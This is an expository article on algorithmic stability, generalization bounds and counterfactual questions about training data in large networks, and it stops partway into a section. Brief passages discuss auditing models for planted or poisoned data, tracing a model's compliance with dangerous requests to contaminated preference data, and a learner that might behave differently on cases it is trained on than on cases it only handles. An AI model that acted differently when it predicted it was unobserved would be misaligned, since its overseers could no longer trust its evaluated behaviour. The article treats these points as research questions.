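# Algorithmic stability and counterfactual questions about training data in large neural networks

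## What it means to ask how a model would differ under other training data

A learning procedure is algorithmically stable if a small change to its training data produces only a small change in the resulting model. Learning theorists have studied this property since the 1970s, mainly to prove guarantees about a model's error on new data. People now ask how a large neural network would have behaved if certain data had never been in its training set, and stability bears on that question too.

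To answer with certainty, someone has to train a second model without the data, which is usually too expensive for a large network. People therefore estimate the answer or reason about it informally, and either way they tend to assume that a small change in the data has a small or at least predictable effect.

### Datasets, learners and measurements

A dataset $S$ is a collection of $n$ examples, such as labelled photographs or documents. The loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. For a language model, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that come next. Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and changes them in many small steps, each lowering the loss on a small batch of examples. The learning algorithm $A$ is this whole procedure, treated as a function that takes a dataset $S$ and returns a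 trained model $A(S)$.

The question also needs a measurement $\phi$ that turns a trained model into a single number, such as its loss on a test sentence or how often it refuses a dangerous request. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) combines training and measurement into one function, $f(w) = \phi(A(w))$, where $w$ lists a weight for each training example, 1 to keep it and 0 to remove it. Asking about missing data then means asking how $f$ changes when some weights go from 1 to 0. A formula gives the answer for linear regression, but for a large network, computing $f$ at a new $w$ generally means training again.

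Two datasets are neighbours if replacing, removing or adding one example turns one into the other. The counterfactual model is the one the same training procedure would have produced from the other dataset.

Two toy learners show how much learning procedures can differ in their sensitivity to replacing one training example. The first outputs the mean of 100 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Replacing one number changes the sum by at most 1, so the mean changes by at most 0.01, whatever the other 99 numbers are. With a million numbers, the mean would change by at most one millionth.

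The second learner outputs the winner of a vote between two options. If the votes split 51 to 50, replacing one vote can change the winner. More data does not remove the problem, since one vote can also change the winner at 500,001 to 500,000. At 60 to 41, however, it would take ten replaced votes, and if 101 voters each toss a fair coin, a one-vote margin occurs only about 16% of the time. Whether majority voting counts as stable therefore depends on whether one means the worst dataset or a typical one, and the formal definitions in the next section specify which. It also depends on what is measured, because replacing one of 101 votes changes an option's share by at most 1/101, even when it changes the winner.

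A large network can resemble both learners at once. If a language model always prints its most probable answer, training it on a neighbouring dataset might change the probability of a refusal only slightly, yet flip the printed answer from refusing to complying.

### One document removed from a language model's corpus

The simplest real example is the effect of one document on a language model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured this effect directly in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. They then compared how accurately the two groups predicted each token (a word or piece of a word) in the document.

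An old news item printed in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models trained without it. A templated notice about stock options scored below 0.04. The method of comparison carries over to current systems, but the sizes of these effects may not, because the models made 60 passes over their data, far more than is usual for large language models.

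The stock notice scores low because the corpus held many near-copies of it, which stayed in when the notice itself was removed. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) points out that near-duplicates appear in the training data both with and without the document under study, and can shrink its apparent effect. Measuring how a document's content affects the model therefore requires removing the copies as well, which is a different change to the data.

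### One run, or the average over many

Zhang and colleagues compared averages because of training noise. Two runs on the same data end in different models, since chance decides the initial weights and the order of the examples, and data augmentation and hardware can add further variation. Write $r$ for all of these random choices together, so that a run produces $A(S, r)$. Changing the dataset from $S$ to $S'$ then has two different effects:

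$$\text{single-run: } \phi(A(S', r)) - \phi(A(S, r))$$

$$\text{average: } \mathbb{E}_r[\phi(A(S', r))] - \mathbb{E}_r[\phi(A(S, r))]$$

The single-run counterfactual is what this particular model would have been if it had been trained on other data with every random choice held the same, while the average counterfactual is what the training procedure would tend to produce on that data.

If $r$ is free to vary, the question of what this model would have been has no single answer. Retraining on $S'$ could give any of a great many models, and even retraining on the unchanged $S$ would give a different one. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and the same seed always yields the same sequence of draws. Fixing the seed and making the hardware behave identically turns $A$ into an ordinary function that maps each dataset to one model. Retraining on $S$ then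 gives the same model again, so the difference is exactly zero, as it should be.

Ilyas and Engstrom put this in terms of prediction error. For any method that predicts a value $\hat f(w)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_r[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2] = (\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}_r[f(w)])^2 + \mathrm{Var}_r[f(w)].$$

A better method can reduce only the first term. The second term is the spread between runs on identical data, and it is zero when the randomness is fixed.

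Averaging single-run answers over many seeds gives the average counterfactual, from which the single-run answers cannot be recovered. Suppose that removing a document raises a model's refusal rate by ten points under half of the seeds and lowers it by ten under the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the document affected every model. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each run as a draw from a distribution that the dataset determines. They found a similar case in a small regression task, where removing one training point moved the mean prediction only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs.

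Fixing the seed doesn't fully settle the single-run question, because "the model trained without the data" can still refer to more than one model. When a document is removed, later examples can move up to fill the gap, which changes every batch after it, or the slot can stay in place with a weight of zero. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps the slot and sums the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, because under an average one missing example rescales all the others. With these rules, and with software and hardware pinned to a single-GPU setup, X replayed part of the training of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, without a random 5% of the examples. The result matched a separately executed reference run bit for bit in all 2,775,208,960 elements of the model. On the smaller Pythia 160M, closing the gaps instead gave a different final state in all four deletions X tried.

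So the single-run counterfactual is well defined once the seed and these conventions are fixed, but the effect may still be large or hard to predict. Majority vote, for example, is deterministic, yet changing one vote reverses the result when the count is 51 to 50.

The average counterfactual takes many training runs to estimate precisely. *TRAP* (2026) notes that comparing one model trained with an example to one trained without it gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs of the small language model GPT-2 to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples. Each of 50 seeds had one run on the full data and 50 runs that each left out one example, and all runs for a seed used the same initialization and batches. The full training set held only 1,024 text sequences.

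Even without training noise, "the influence" of a training example can mean different things, depending on what is measured and how the data is changed. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple classifier of clothing images. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the test loss gave a substantially different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for a class. Removing an example and giving it extra weight also led to different rankings. The classifier has exactly one best solution, so the effects could be computed accurately, and approximation error cannot explain the differences.

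### Who asks, and what they need from the answer

Developers ask how a model would differ under other training data when they find a bad behaviour and want to trace it to the data that caused it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this for OLMo 2, an open language model that complied with dangerous requests if the user appended harmless formatting instructions. They traced the fault to contaminated preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). Retraining without the top-ranked examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, and retraining with those examples' labels switched reduced it by 78%. The average counterfactual is enough for such a repair, because the repaired model comes from a new training run, but explaining what one deployed model did requires the single-run counterfactual.

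Deletion on request is more demanding. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a model was trained unlawfully, authorities might order the developer to erase data or retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary of European Data Protection Board guidance by the law firm CMS. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only that the distribution of altered models over training runs is approximately indistinguishable from the distribution of models retrained without the data. Agreement on a single measurement is far from sufficient. A model that refuses every question about the deleted text looks as if it has forgotten it, but a retrained model might still answer some of those questions partly correctly. Stability would help, because if one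 person's data barely shifts the distribution of trained models, the existing model is already close to the standard. A later section covers training methods that guarantee this stability.

An auditor searching a model for planted data benefits if the model is unstable with respect to the planted text, because the text's effect has to stand out from training noise. The nearest controlled setting is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which was built to study memorization. Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained language models of 1 and 8 billion parameters in pairs, one on a standard corpus and one on the same corpus with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted. In the smaller of the two corpus sizes, 100 billion tokens, the insertions made up 0.08% of the tokens. The number of times each text was inserted, from zero up to 256, was chosen at random, so the texts left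 out serve as a comparison group, and a single trained model yields an average effect over many texts. The models memorized a text less well when the surrounding corpus was larger. A real auditor is in a harder position, because they have only one model, with no counterpart trained without the planted text, and the adversary did not choose the texts at random.

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, depends on the same link between data and behaviour. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) observe that most current methods work by shaping the training data. These methods range from fine-tuning on chosen examples to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model using people's preferences between answers. Developers who use them rely on a given change in the data to produce the intended change in behaviour.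 Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that nobody yet understands how data affects behaviour well enough to justify confidence in this approach for advanced systems.

The paper also describes how the link could be abrupt. In Bayesian statistics, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss can be favoured while data is scarce, with a more complicated and accurate one favoured once the number of examples passes a threshold. If the simple solution is a misaligned shortcut, the amount of data determines whether it is favoured, and near the threshold a modest change in that amount could change the outcome. This result is a theorem about Bayesian inference, not about the gradient methods used to train real networks. In an experiment the paper cites, ordinary training of transformers (the usual architecture of language models) first approached a simpler solution and then settled on a more complex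 one, but this is suggestive at most.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses counterfactual reasoning about data in a proposed training scheme called counterfactual oversight, which he describes in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* (undated). The system acts first, and a random draw then determines whether a human evaluator labels that decision and the system trains on it. Any decision may become training data, and the system cannot tell in advance which ones will, so there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases it merely handles. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. He requires only that the learner be unable to predict the draw. He states no stability condition, although every labelled decision changes the dataset and therefore the learner that makes the next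 decision.

It is not obvious whether his argument needs such a condition, or whether any of these uses needs stability as strong as the mean's, which has a limit that holds for every dataset. The question for each use is which kind of stability it needs and which kinds large neural networks have.

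## Definitions of stability and what the classical theorems prove

Learning theorists use the word "stability" for several different limits on how much one example can matter. Take a dataset $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ and one more example $z'$. Write $S^i$ for the neighbouring dataset in which $z'$ takes the place of $z_i$, and $\ell(A(S), z)$ for the loss of the trained model on an example $z$. The replacement changes that loss by

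$$\Delta_i(z) = \ell(A(S^i), z) - \ell(A(S), z).$$

Most definitions bound this quantity. They differ in whether they average over datasets or take the worst one, and in which examples $z$ they cover. Wherever an average or a probability appears, $z'$, the examples in $S$ and any new test example $z$ are independent draws from one distribution. For now, the learner is deterministic and unaffected by the order of its examples, so the position $i$ makes no difference.

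### Five definitions, from weakest to strongest

On-average stability concerns the loss on the replaced example itself:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{S,z'}[\Delta_i(z_i)]\big| \le \beta.$$

Increases and decreases can cancel in this average. Hypothesis stability rules out the cancellation by averaging the size of the change. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define one version at a new example and another, pointwise hypothesis stability, at the example that left the training set:

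$$\mathbb{E}_{S,z',z}|\Delta_i(z)| \le \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{S,z'}|\Delta_i(z_i)| \le \beta.$$

A small average still leaves room for rare, large changes. Stability with tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ limits how often they occur:

$$\mathbb{P}_{S,z'}\Big(\sup_z |\Delta_i(z)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le \delta.$$

Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-Everywhere Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Error*, proved generalization bounds under conditions of this kind. Uniform stability allows no exceptions at all:

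$$\sup_{S,z',z} |\Delta_i(z)| \le \beta.$$

The definition includes no probability distribution, so the bound must hold even for datasets that nobody would ever collect. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, consider this too restrictive for some situations.

Parameter stability compares the learned weights $\theta$ instead of the losses:

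$$\sup_{S,z'} \|\theta(S^i) - \theta(S)\| \le \alpha.$$

Parameter stability implies uniform stability, with $\beta = L\alpha$, if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the loss on any example by at most $Ld$. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues make this argument for linear predictors in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity* (2017) and note that the converse can fail. For example, reordering a neural network's hidden units moves the weights a long way without changing any prediction.

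Uniform stability is the case $\varepsilon = \beta$, $\delta = 0$ of the definition with a failure probability. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, that definition implies both versions of hypothesis stability with $\beta = \varepsilon + \delta M$, because the change is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and at most $M$ otherwise. The pointwise version implies on-average stability, but the version at new examples does not, so not every definition in the order from weakest to strongest implies the ones before it.

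Real training is random, so the definition of $\Delta_i$ must specify how to treat the random choices $r$. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) describes two standard options. One requires stability with high probability over $r$, which fits the single-run counterfactual. The other averages the loss over $r$ and requires only that the average be stable, which fits the average counterfactual. A learner can meet the second requirement and fail the first, because opposite effects under different seeds cancel in the average, as they did for the refusal rate in the previous section.

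### Learners that separate the definitions

A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same model satisfies every definition with $\beta = 0$, even if that model predicts badly. Stability limits how much a model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on new data, but it does not guarantee that either is good.

A lookup table stores each training input with its label and answers 0 for any input it has not seen. If inputs never repeat and labels are fair coin tosses (0 or 1), the table makes no errors on its training data but errs half the time on new data. Stability is measured here with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Replacing an entry does not change the table's answer at a new input, so its hypothesis stability at new examples is 0, the best possible value. However, the loss on the replaced example rises from 0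 to 1 whenever its label was 1, so on-average stability is 0.5. Someone who removes a document from a training set and then tests the model only on unrelated prompts can miss the effect of the removal in the same way.

Majority vote, the second toy learner of the previous section, fails differently. In the worst case, replacing one vote completely reverses the result, but with 101 fair coin tosses as votes, replacing a random vote with a new toss changes the winner about 4% of the time. For the winner to change, the count has to be 51 to 50 (a probability of about 16%), the replaced vote has to come from the winning side (about half), and the new vote has to go to the other side (half).

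| Learner, under 0–1 loss | On-average | Hypothesis (new example) | Chance that some loss changes | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of 101 fair coin tosses | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Lookup table with coin-toss labels | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column holds only zeros and ones because a deterministic classifier is either right or wrong on each example. Under 0–1 loss, replacing a training example changes the loss on any given example by 0 or 1, so the classifier's uniform stability $\beta$ is also 0 or 1. If $\beta = 0$, no replacement ever changes a prediction. Replacing examples one at a time can turn any dataset into any other of the same size, so the learner must then return the same classifier for all of them. As Bousquet and Elisseeff observe, every classifier that uses its data therefore has $\beta = 1$, and uniform stability gives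 no useful bound for it.

They avoid this problem by measuring a smoother loss. Many classifiers compute a score and answer with its sign. The smoother loss is 1 for a score on the wrong side of zero, 0 for a score on the right side by at least a margin $c$, and falls linearly from 1 to 0 in between. If replacing one training example moves every score by at most $s$, this loss moves by at most $s/c$. A language model's printed answer behaves like the deterministic classifier, while the probability behind that answer behaves like the score. A claim that a model is uniformly stable must therefore specify what is measured.

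Another option is to average the change in loss, as hypothesis stability does, rather than take the worst case. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the majority label of the $k$ closest training examples. Removing an example can change the prediction only if it was among those $k$, and by symmetry this has probability at most $k/n$. With $k = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, hypothesis stability under 0–1 loss is thus at most 0.0001, although uniform stability is 1. The training error is 0 (assuming distinct inputs), so it is no guide to the true error. The leave-one-out error, which tests the model on each example after training without it, works much better. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for learners with hypothesis stability puts the true error at most about 0.08 above the leave-one-out error, with 95% confidence. Large networks often reach near-zero training error too,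 so this example is also relevant to them.

### The expected gap is the average effect of replacing one example

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average loss on new data, $R(A(S)) = \mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(A(S), z)$, and its average loss on its training data, $R_{\text{emp}}(A(S)) = \frac1n\sum_i \ell(A(S), z_i)$. An identity relates the expected gap to stability, and proving it only requires renaming variables.

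Start with the loss on new data. The example $z'$ is new to the model $A(S)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_S[R(A(S))] = \mathbb{E}_{S,z'}[\ell(A(S), z')].$$

Next, exchange the roles of $z_i$ and $z'$. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them cannot change an expectation. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^i$ and makes $z_i$ the new example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S,z'}[\ell(A(S), z')] = \mathbb{E}_{S,z'}[\ell(A(S^i), z_i)].$$

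The expected training loss is the average over $i$ of $\mathbb{E}_S[\ell(A(S), z_i)]$. Subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S[R(A(S)) - R_{\text{emp}}(A(S))] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{S,z'}\big[\ell(A(S^i), z_i) - \ell(A(S), z_i)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average increase in the loss on an example when another example replaces it in training. The identity holds without assuming stability, convexity or a limit on model size. On-average stability bounds this same quantity, so a learner is on-average stable with parameter $\beta$ exactly when the absolute value of its expected gap is at most $\beta$.

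Predicting coin tosses by majority vote provides a check. In 101 fair tosses, the majority side gets about 54% of the votes on average, so the average training error is about 46%, while the error on a new toss is 50%. The gap of about 4 percentage points equals the chance that replacing one toss with a new one switches the majority from the removed toss's side to the other.

The identity lets us estimate the average replace-one effect without retraining. If a network has an average loss of 0.10 on its training data and 0.12 on new data from the same source, the average effect is about 0.02. One run gives only an estimate, because the identity averages over datasets and because documents scraped from the web come in clusters, so they are not quite independent draws. An average of 0.02 could mean that every example has an effect of 0.02, or that 2% of examples have an effect of 1 and the rest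 have none. The two documents in the previous section, one with a memorization score of 0.65 and one below 0.04, suggest that the effects are very uneven, so the average can be badly misleading about a particular document.

### From the average to a single training set

A bound on the average gap over datasets still allows a large gap on a particular dataset. If a learner is uniformly stable, however, the gap is unlikely to be far from its mean. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved this with McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of $n$ independent inputs that changes by at most $c$ when one input changes. The probability that such a function exceeds its mean by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2/(nc^2))$.

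To apply it, treat the gap as a function of the $n$ examples and replace one of them. The loss on new data changes by at most $\beta$. The training loss also changes by at most $\beta$ because the model has changed, plus at most $M/n$ because one of the $n$ examples in the average is different. Altogether $c = 2\beta + M/n$. By the identity, the mean of the gap is at most $\beta$. Setting the probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

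$$R(A(S)) \le R_{\text{emp}}(A(S)) + \beta + (2n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound has a different constant because they define stability by removing an example. If a removal changes the loss by at most $\beta_{\text{rem}}$, a replacement changes it by at most $2\beta_{\text{rem}}$, since removing the differing example from either neighbouring dataset leaves the same smaller dataset.

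The bound's usefulness depends on the term $2n\beta$. If $\beta$ shrinks like $1/n$, that term stays constant and the bound on the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but if $\beta$ shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows.

### A kernel method, worked through

Kernel methods are among the learners whose uniform stability theorists can actually compute. They predict through a function $k(x, x')$ that measures the similarity of two inputs. The learner picks the function $f$ that minimizes

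$$F(f) = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell(f, z_j) + \lambda\|f\|^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda\|f\|^2$ discourages complicated functions. In the simplest case $f(x) = w\cdot x$ is linear and $\|f\|$ is the length of the weight vector $w$. The loss must be convex in the prediction and change by at most $\sigma$ per unit change in it. The inputs must satisfy $k(x,x) \le \kappa^2$, which in the linear case means that no input vector is longer than $\kappa$.

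Let $f$ minimize $F$, and let $g$ minimize the same objective without the term for example $i$. The penalty curves both objectives, so moving from either minimizer to the other raises its objective by at least $\lambda\|g - f\|^2$. Add the two inequalities. Everything cancels except the term for example $i$:

$$2\lambda\|g-f\|^2 \;\le\; \frac1n\big(\ell(g, z_i) - \ell(f, z_i)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{n}\,|g(x_i) - f(x_i)| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma\kappa}{n}\,\|g-f\|.$$

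Dividing by $2\lambda\|g-f\|$ gives $\|g - f\| \le \sigma\kappa/(2\lambda n)$, which is a form of parameter stability. A function that moves by this much changes its prediction anywhere by at most $\kappa$ times as much, and the loss by at most $\sigma$ times that:

$$\beta_{\text{rem}} \le \frac{\sigma^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

All of the stability comes from the convex loss and the penalty. The first step of the argument relies on each objective rising steadily away from a single minimum. That step does not carry over to neural networks, because their training objective is not convex in the weights. A later section discusses extending such arguments to gradient descent.

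Take $\sigma = \kappa = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, with losses between 0 and 1. For $\lambda = 1$, removing an example changes no loss by more than 0.00005, and the bound on the gap at 95% confidence is about 0.04. For $\lambda = 0.01$, removing an example still changes no loss by more than 0.005, but the bound on the gap rises to 2.47. This bound is vacuous because losses between 0 and 1 cannot produce a gap above 1.

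The smaller penalty is the more interesting case, because $\lambda = 1$ with these constants keeps every prediction within 0.5 of zero, whatever the data. The smaller penalty, 0.01, equals $1/\sqrt n$ here. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) notes that a penalty of this order gives the best expected loss for convex problems in general, and that the stability parameter is then also of order $1/\sqrt n$. The 2002 bound therefore gives no useful guarantee at the penalty that theory recommends.

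Bousquet and Elisseeff also concluded that a learner stable in their sense must depart significantly from minimizing its training loss, and so must accept some training errors. This is in tension with the behavior of networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, even when the labels are random, as a later section discusses.

### Sharper bounds, and how much they help

McDiarmid's inequality uses only the size of each example's effect on the gap, but the gap has more structure. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) approximates the gap to within $2\beta$ by an average of $n$ terms. The term for example $i$ is the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on $z_i$, for a model trained with $z_i$ swapped out. Since $z_i$ is also new data to that model, the term is zero on average once the other examples are fixed, and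 terms with this property largely cancel each other.

Feldman and Vondrák had already found in 2018 that the dependence on stability could improve from $\sqrt n\,\beta$ to $\sqrt\beta$. They borrowed a proof technique from differential privacy, a guarantee that a later section defines. They also bounded the average squared gap by $16\beta^2 + 2/n$ for losses between 0 and 1. In 2019 Feldman and Vondrák reached a bound of order

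$$\beta \log n \,\log(n/\delta) + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n},$$

which for $\beta$ of order $1/\sqrt n$ nearly matches the sampling error of a learner that ignores its data. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy removed one logarithm with a much shorter proof. In a preprint from August 2026, *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), the last factor of $\log n$ disappears as well.

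These results all give rates, but the constants also matter for any particular dataset. The table below applies the published constants to the kernel learner, again at 95% confidence and with losses between 0 and 1. Where a paper bounds an average power of the gap, Markov's inequality converts that into a bound at 95% confidence. The table omits the 2019 bound by Feldman and Vondrák because its constant is unspecified.

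| Bound | Dependence on $\beta$ and $n$ | $n=10^4$, $\lambda=1$ | $n=10^4$, $\lambda=0.01$ | $n=10^6$, $\lambda=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\sqrt n\,\beta + 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.04 | 2.47 | 2.45 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, high probability | $\sqrt\beta + 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.31 | 2.56 | 0.81 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, squared gap | $\beta + 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
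| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | $\beta\log n + 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.57 | 39 | 5.6 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\beta + 1/\sqrt n$ | 0.09 | 2.75 | 0.28 |

With 10,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.01$, every bound in the table is vacuous except the one on the squared gap. The better rates help more as the data grows. At a million examples, the 2002 bound has hardly changed, while the 2026 bound has fallen to 0.28.

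The squared-gap bound weakens quickly as the required confidence rises, despite its apparent advantage. Feldman and Vondrák point out that developers usually train many models and keep the one with the best result. The bound then has to hold for all of them at once. With 1,000 models, a failure probability of 0.00005 for each limits the overall failure probability to 5%. At $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this stricter requirement raises the 2002 bound from 0.04 to 0.07 and the squared-gap bound from 0.06 to 2.0.

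The rates in these bounds can hardly be improved. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that a gap of order $\beta + M/\sqrt n$ is sometimes unavoidable. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026), another preprint from August 2026, extends this to high confidence by constructing a learner whose gap matches the newest upper bound, up to constants, at essentially every confidence level. The learner is artificial and impractical, with a number of features that grows exponentially in $n$, but it shows that uniform stability and a bounded loss alone cannot guarantee a better rate. Dewasurendra concludes that a better guarantee for a particular optimizer must also use other properties, such as curvature or the randomness of training.

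High-probability bounds on the gap between training loss and true loss also have a floor that does not depend on stability. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, note that these bounds stop improving once $\beta$ falls below $M/\sqrt n$. Even a constant model's training loss differs from its true loss because the sample is random. With 10,000 examples, the 2002 bound never drops below 0.012 at 95% confidence, even if $\beta$ is a millionth. For questions about a removed document, $\beta$ is the relevant number, and the generalization bound is a poor substitute for it.

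### Replacing many examples

Most practical questions concern more than one example, such as all the documents by one author or a whole batch of contaminated data. Uniform stability covers these cases by chaining. Let $S_0$ be the original dataset and replace examples one at a time until $S_k$ differs from it in $k$ places. Each step joins two neighbouring datasets, so

$$|\ell(A(S_k), z) - \ell(A(S_0), z)| \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} |\ell(A(S_j), z) - \ell(A(S_{j-1}), z)| \le k\beta.$$

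For the kernel learner with 10,000 examples and $\lambda = 1$, $\beta$ is 0.0001, so replacing 100 examples changes the loss on any input by at most 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the bound for replacing the same 100 examples, 1% of the data, is 1, which is vacuous for losses between 0 and 1. More generally, if $\beta = C/n$ for a constant $C$, replacing a fraction $q$ of the data changes the loss by at most $Cq$. If $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, the bound becomes vacuous after $\sqrt n$ replacements, a fraction of the data that approaches zero as $n$ grows.

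The sum is a worst case, in which all $k$ changes push the loss on the same example in the same direction. The effects of random changes would often partly cancel, but the effects of deliberately chosen changes, or of removing many documents on one subject, may not.

Chaining also works for hypothesis stability if the replacements are random, because every intermediate dataset is then still a random sample and the average bound applies to each step. It fails when someone chooses the replacements. Suppose 1,001 people vote and each has a 60% chance of preferring the first option. The chance that a random replacement reverses the result is less than one in a billion. But with a typical count of 601 to 400, someone who can choose which votes to change can reverse the result with only 101 replacements. The intermediate datasets are so unlikely that they contribute almost nothing to the average.

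Deletion requests and planted data, described in the previous section, both involve examples that somebody selected, so average stability offers no guarantee for them. The average forms are enough for retraining on a fresh random sample from the same source.

### When learning requires stability

The bounds so far show that stability is sufficient for a small gap. Whether it is also necessary depends on the definition of stability. Uniform stability is not necessary. For example, majority vote identifies the more popular of two options more reliably as the number of votes grows, unless the options are exactly tied in the population, but its uniform stability under 0–1 loss stays at 1 however many votes there are.

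By the identity, the expected gap vanishes as the data grows only if the average replace-one effect vanishes too, so on-average stability is necessary for a vanishing expected gap. A small gap is not enough for learning, however, since a constant model has no expected gap and learns nothing. The stronger results therefore relate stability to learnability, which means that there is a procedure whose loss approaches the best achievable in some class of models as the data grows.

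Liu and colleagues summarize two theorems that connect stability to generalization and learnability. Mukherjee, Niyogi, Poggio and Rifkin proved in 2006 that for learners that minimize the training loss, a form of leave-one-out stability is both necessary and sufficient for generalization and learnability. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan showed in 2010 that on-average replace-one stability is also necessary and sufficient for them in a much more general setting. Kutin and Niyogi had earlier reached a similar equivalence for a condition they call training stability, working in the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework, the standard formal model of learning from random examples.

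If a network's loss on new data is close to its loss on the training data, the typical training example has little net effect on the network's loss on that same example. Good performance does not guarantee the kind of stability a counterfactual question needs, because the stability conditions necessary for good performance are averages over random datasets. A network could satisfy them and still depend heavily on one document in ten thousand, or change completely after a carefully chosen replacement.

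### What the bounds leave open

Uniform stability limits how much the loss can change, and this implies limits for some other measurements $\phi$ but not all. A language model's loss on a text is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that text, so if the loss on a refusal changes by at most $\beta$, the probability of that exact refusal changes by at most a factor of $e^\beta$. (This loss has no upper limit, so the generalization bounds need a capped version of it.) Bousquet and Elisseeff also define error stability, which requires only that the average loss over new data stay nearly constant. A learner could meet that condition while switching between two models that are equally accurate but disagree on a tenth of all inputs. A benchmark score that stays nearly the same after some data is removed is therefore evidence of little beyond error stability.

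The theorems also don't establish whether replacing an example raises or lowers the loss. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, in one particular wording, with probability 0.90, and that uniform stability holds for its loss with $\beta = 0.01$. After one example is replaced, the probability lies between about 0.891 and 0.909. This range rules out any single example being responsible for the refusals, but it doesn't show whether the replacement makes the model slightly safer or slightly less safe. With $\beta = 1$ the range runs from 0.33 to 1, and $\beta$ gives no information about where in that range the retrained model's probability would fall.

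## Whether counterfactual reasoning about data needs stability

A stability bound limits how far a model could have moved under different data. Someone who asks about missing data usually wants to know where the model would have ended up. The case that such a forecast depends on something like stability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Retraining a large model for every question about its data costs too much.
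2. The answer must therefore come from a cheap predictor that uses the training run that took place.
3. Such a predictor extrapolates from the actual dataset to the changed one, and extrapolation fails if small changes to the data have erratic effects.

Conclusion: reasoning about how a large model would differ under other data presupposes that training responds to its data in some regular way.

The first premise is widely accepted in the field. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes retraining without each example as typically infeasible, and Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, make the same point about training a large model on every candidate dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom include the second premise in their definition of the task, where a predictor $\hat f$ is an explicit function that is fast to compute and close to the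 true output $f$.

The second premise applies only to questions about what a different training run would produce. Christiano's counterfactual oversight, described earlier, compares decisions of the same learner, so it does not require predicting a retrained model's behavior or assuming stability to make that prediction.

The third premise is less secure, because "erratic" could mean that the effects are large or that they are hard to extrapolate.

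### Two functions of one data weight

Fix the seed and let the weight $w$ of a single example vary from 1 (kept) to 0 (removed). Suppose the model's loss on some test sentence is 2 when the example is present, and consider two ways the loss might depend on $w$:

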